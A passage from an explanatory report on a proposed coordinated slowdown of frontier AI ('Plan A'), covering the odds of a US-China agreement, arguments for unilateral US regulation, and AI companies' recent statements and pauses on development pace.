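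Another criticism is that detailed plans leave too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues the opposite. A slower pace would indeed give people more chances to correct mistakes, provided the agreement could change as they learned.

Reaching an agreement may be the hardest part. NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, argues that China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. Alexander gives a 15% chance that negotiations would produce a well-designed pause if the United States sought one now. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks Plan A would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends a more modest approach called "AI safety in parallel".

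Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Acting first would therefore disadvantage the United States less than it seems, but American regulation would slow Chinese developers less if they made more of the advances themselves.

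Some AI companies have started to ask for a slower pace. In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Neither promise limits how fast a company can develop AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported.

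OpenAI also halted part of its own training for two weeks in August for safety reasons, according to *Path to Astra*. Two weeks can be enough to fix a flaw in a company's security, but not to deploy any of the biological defences described earlier.
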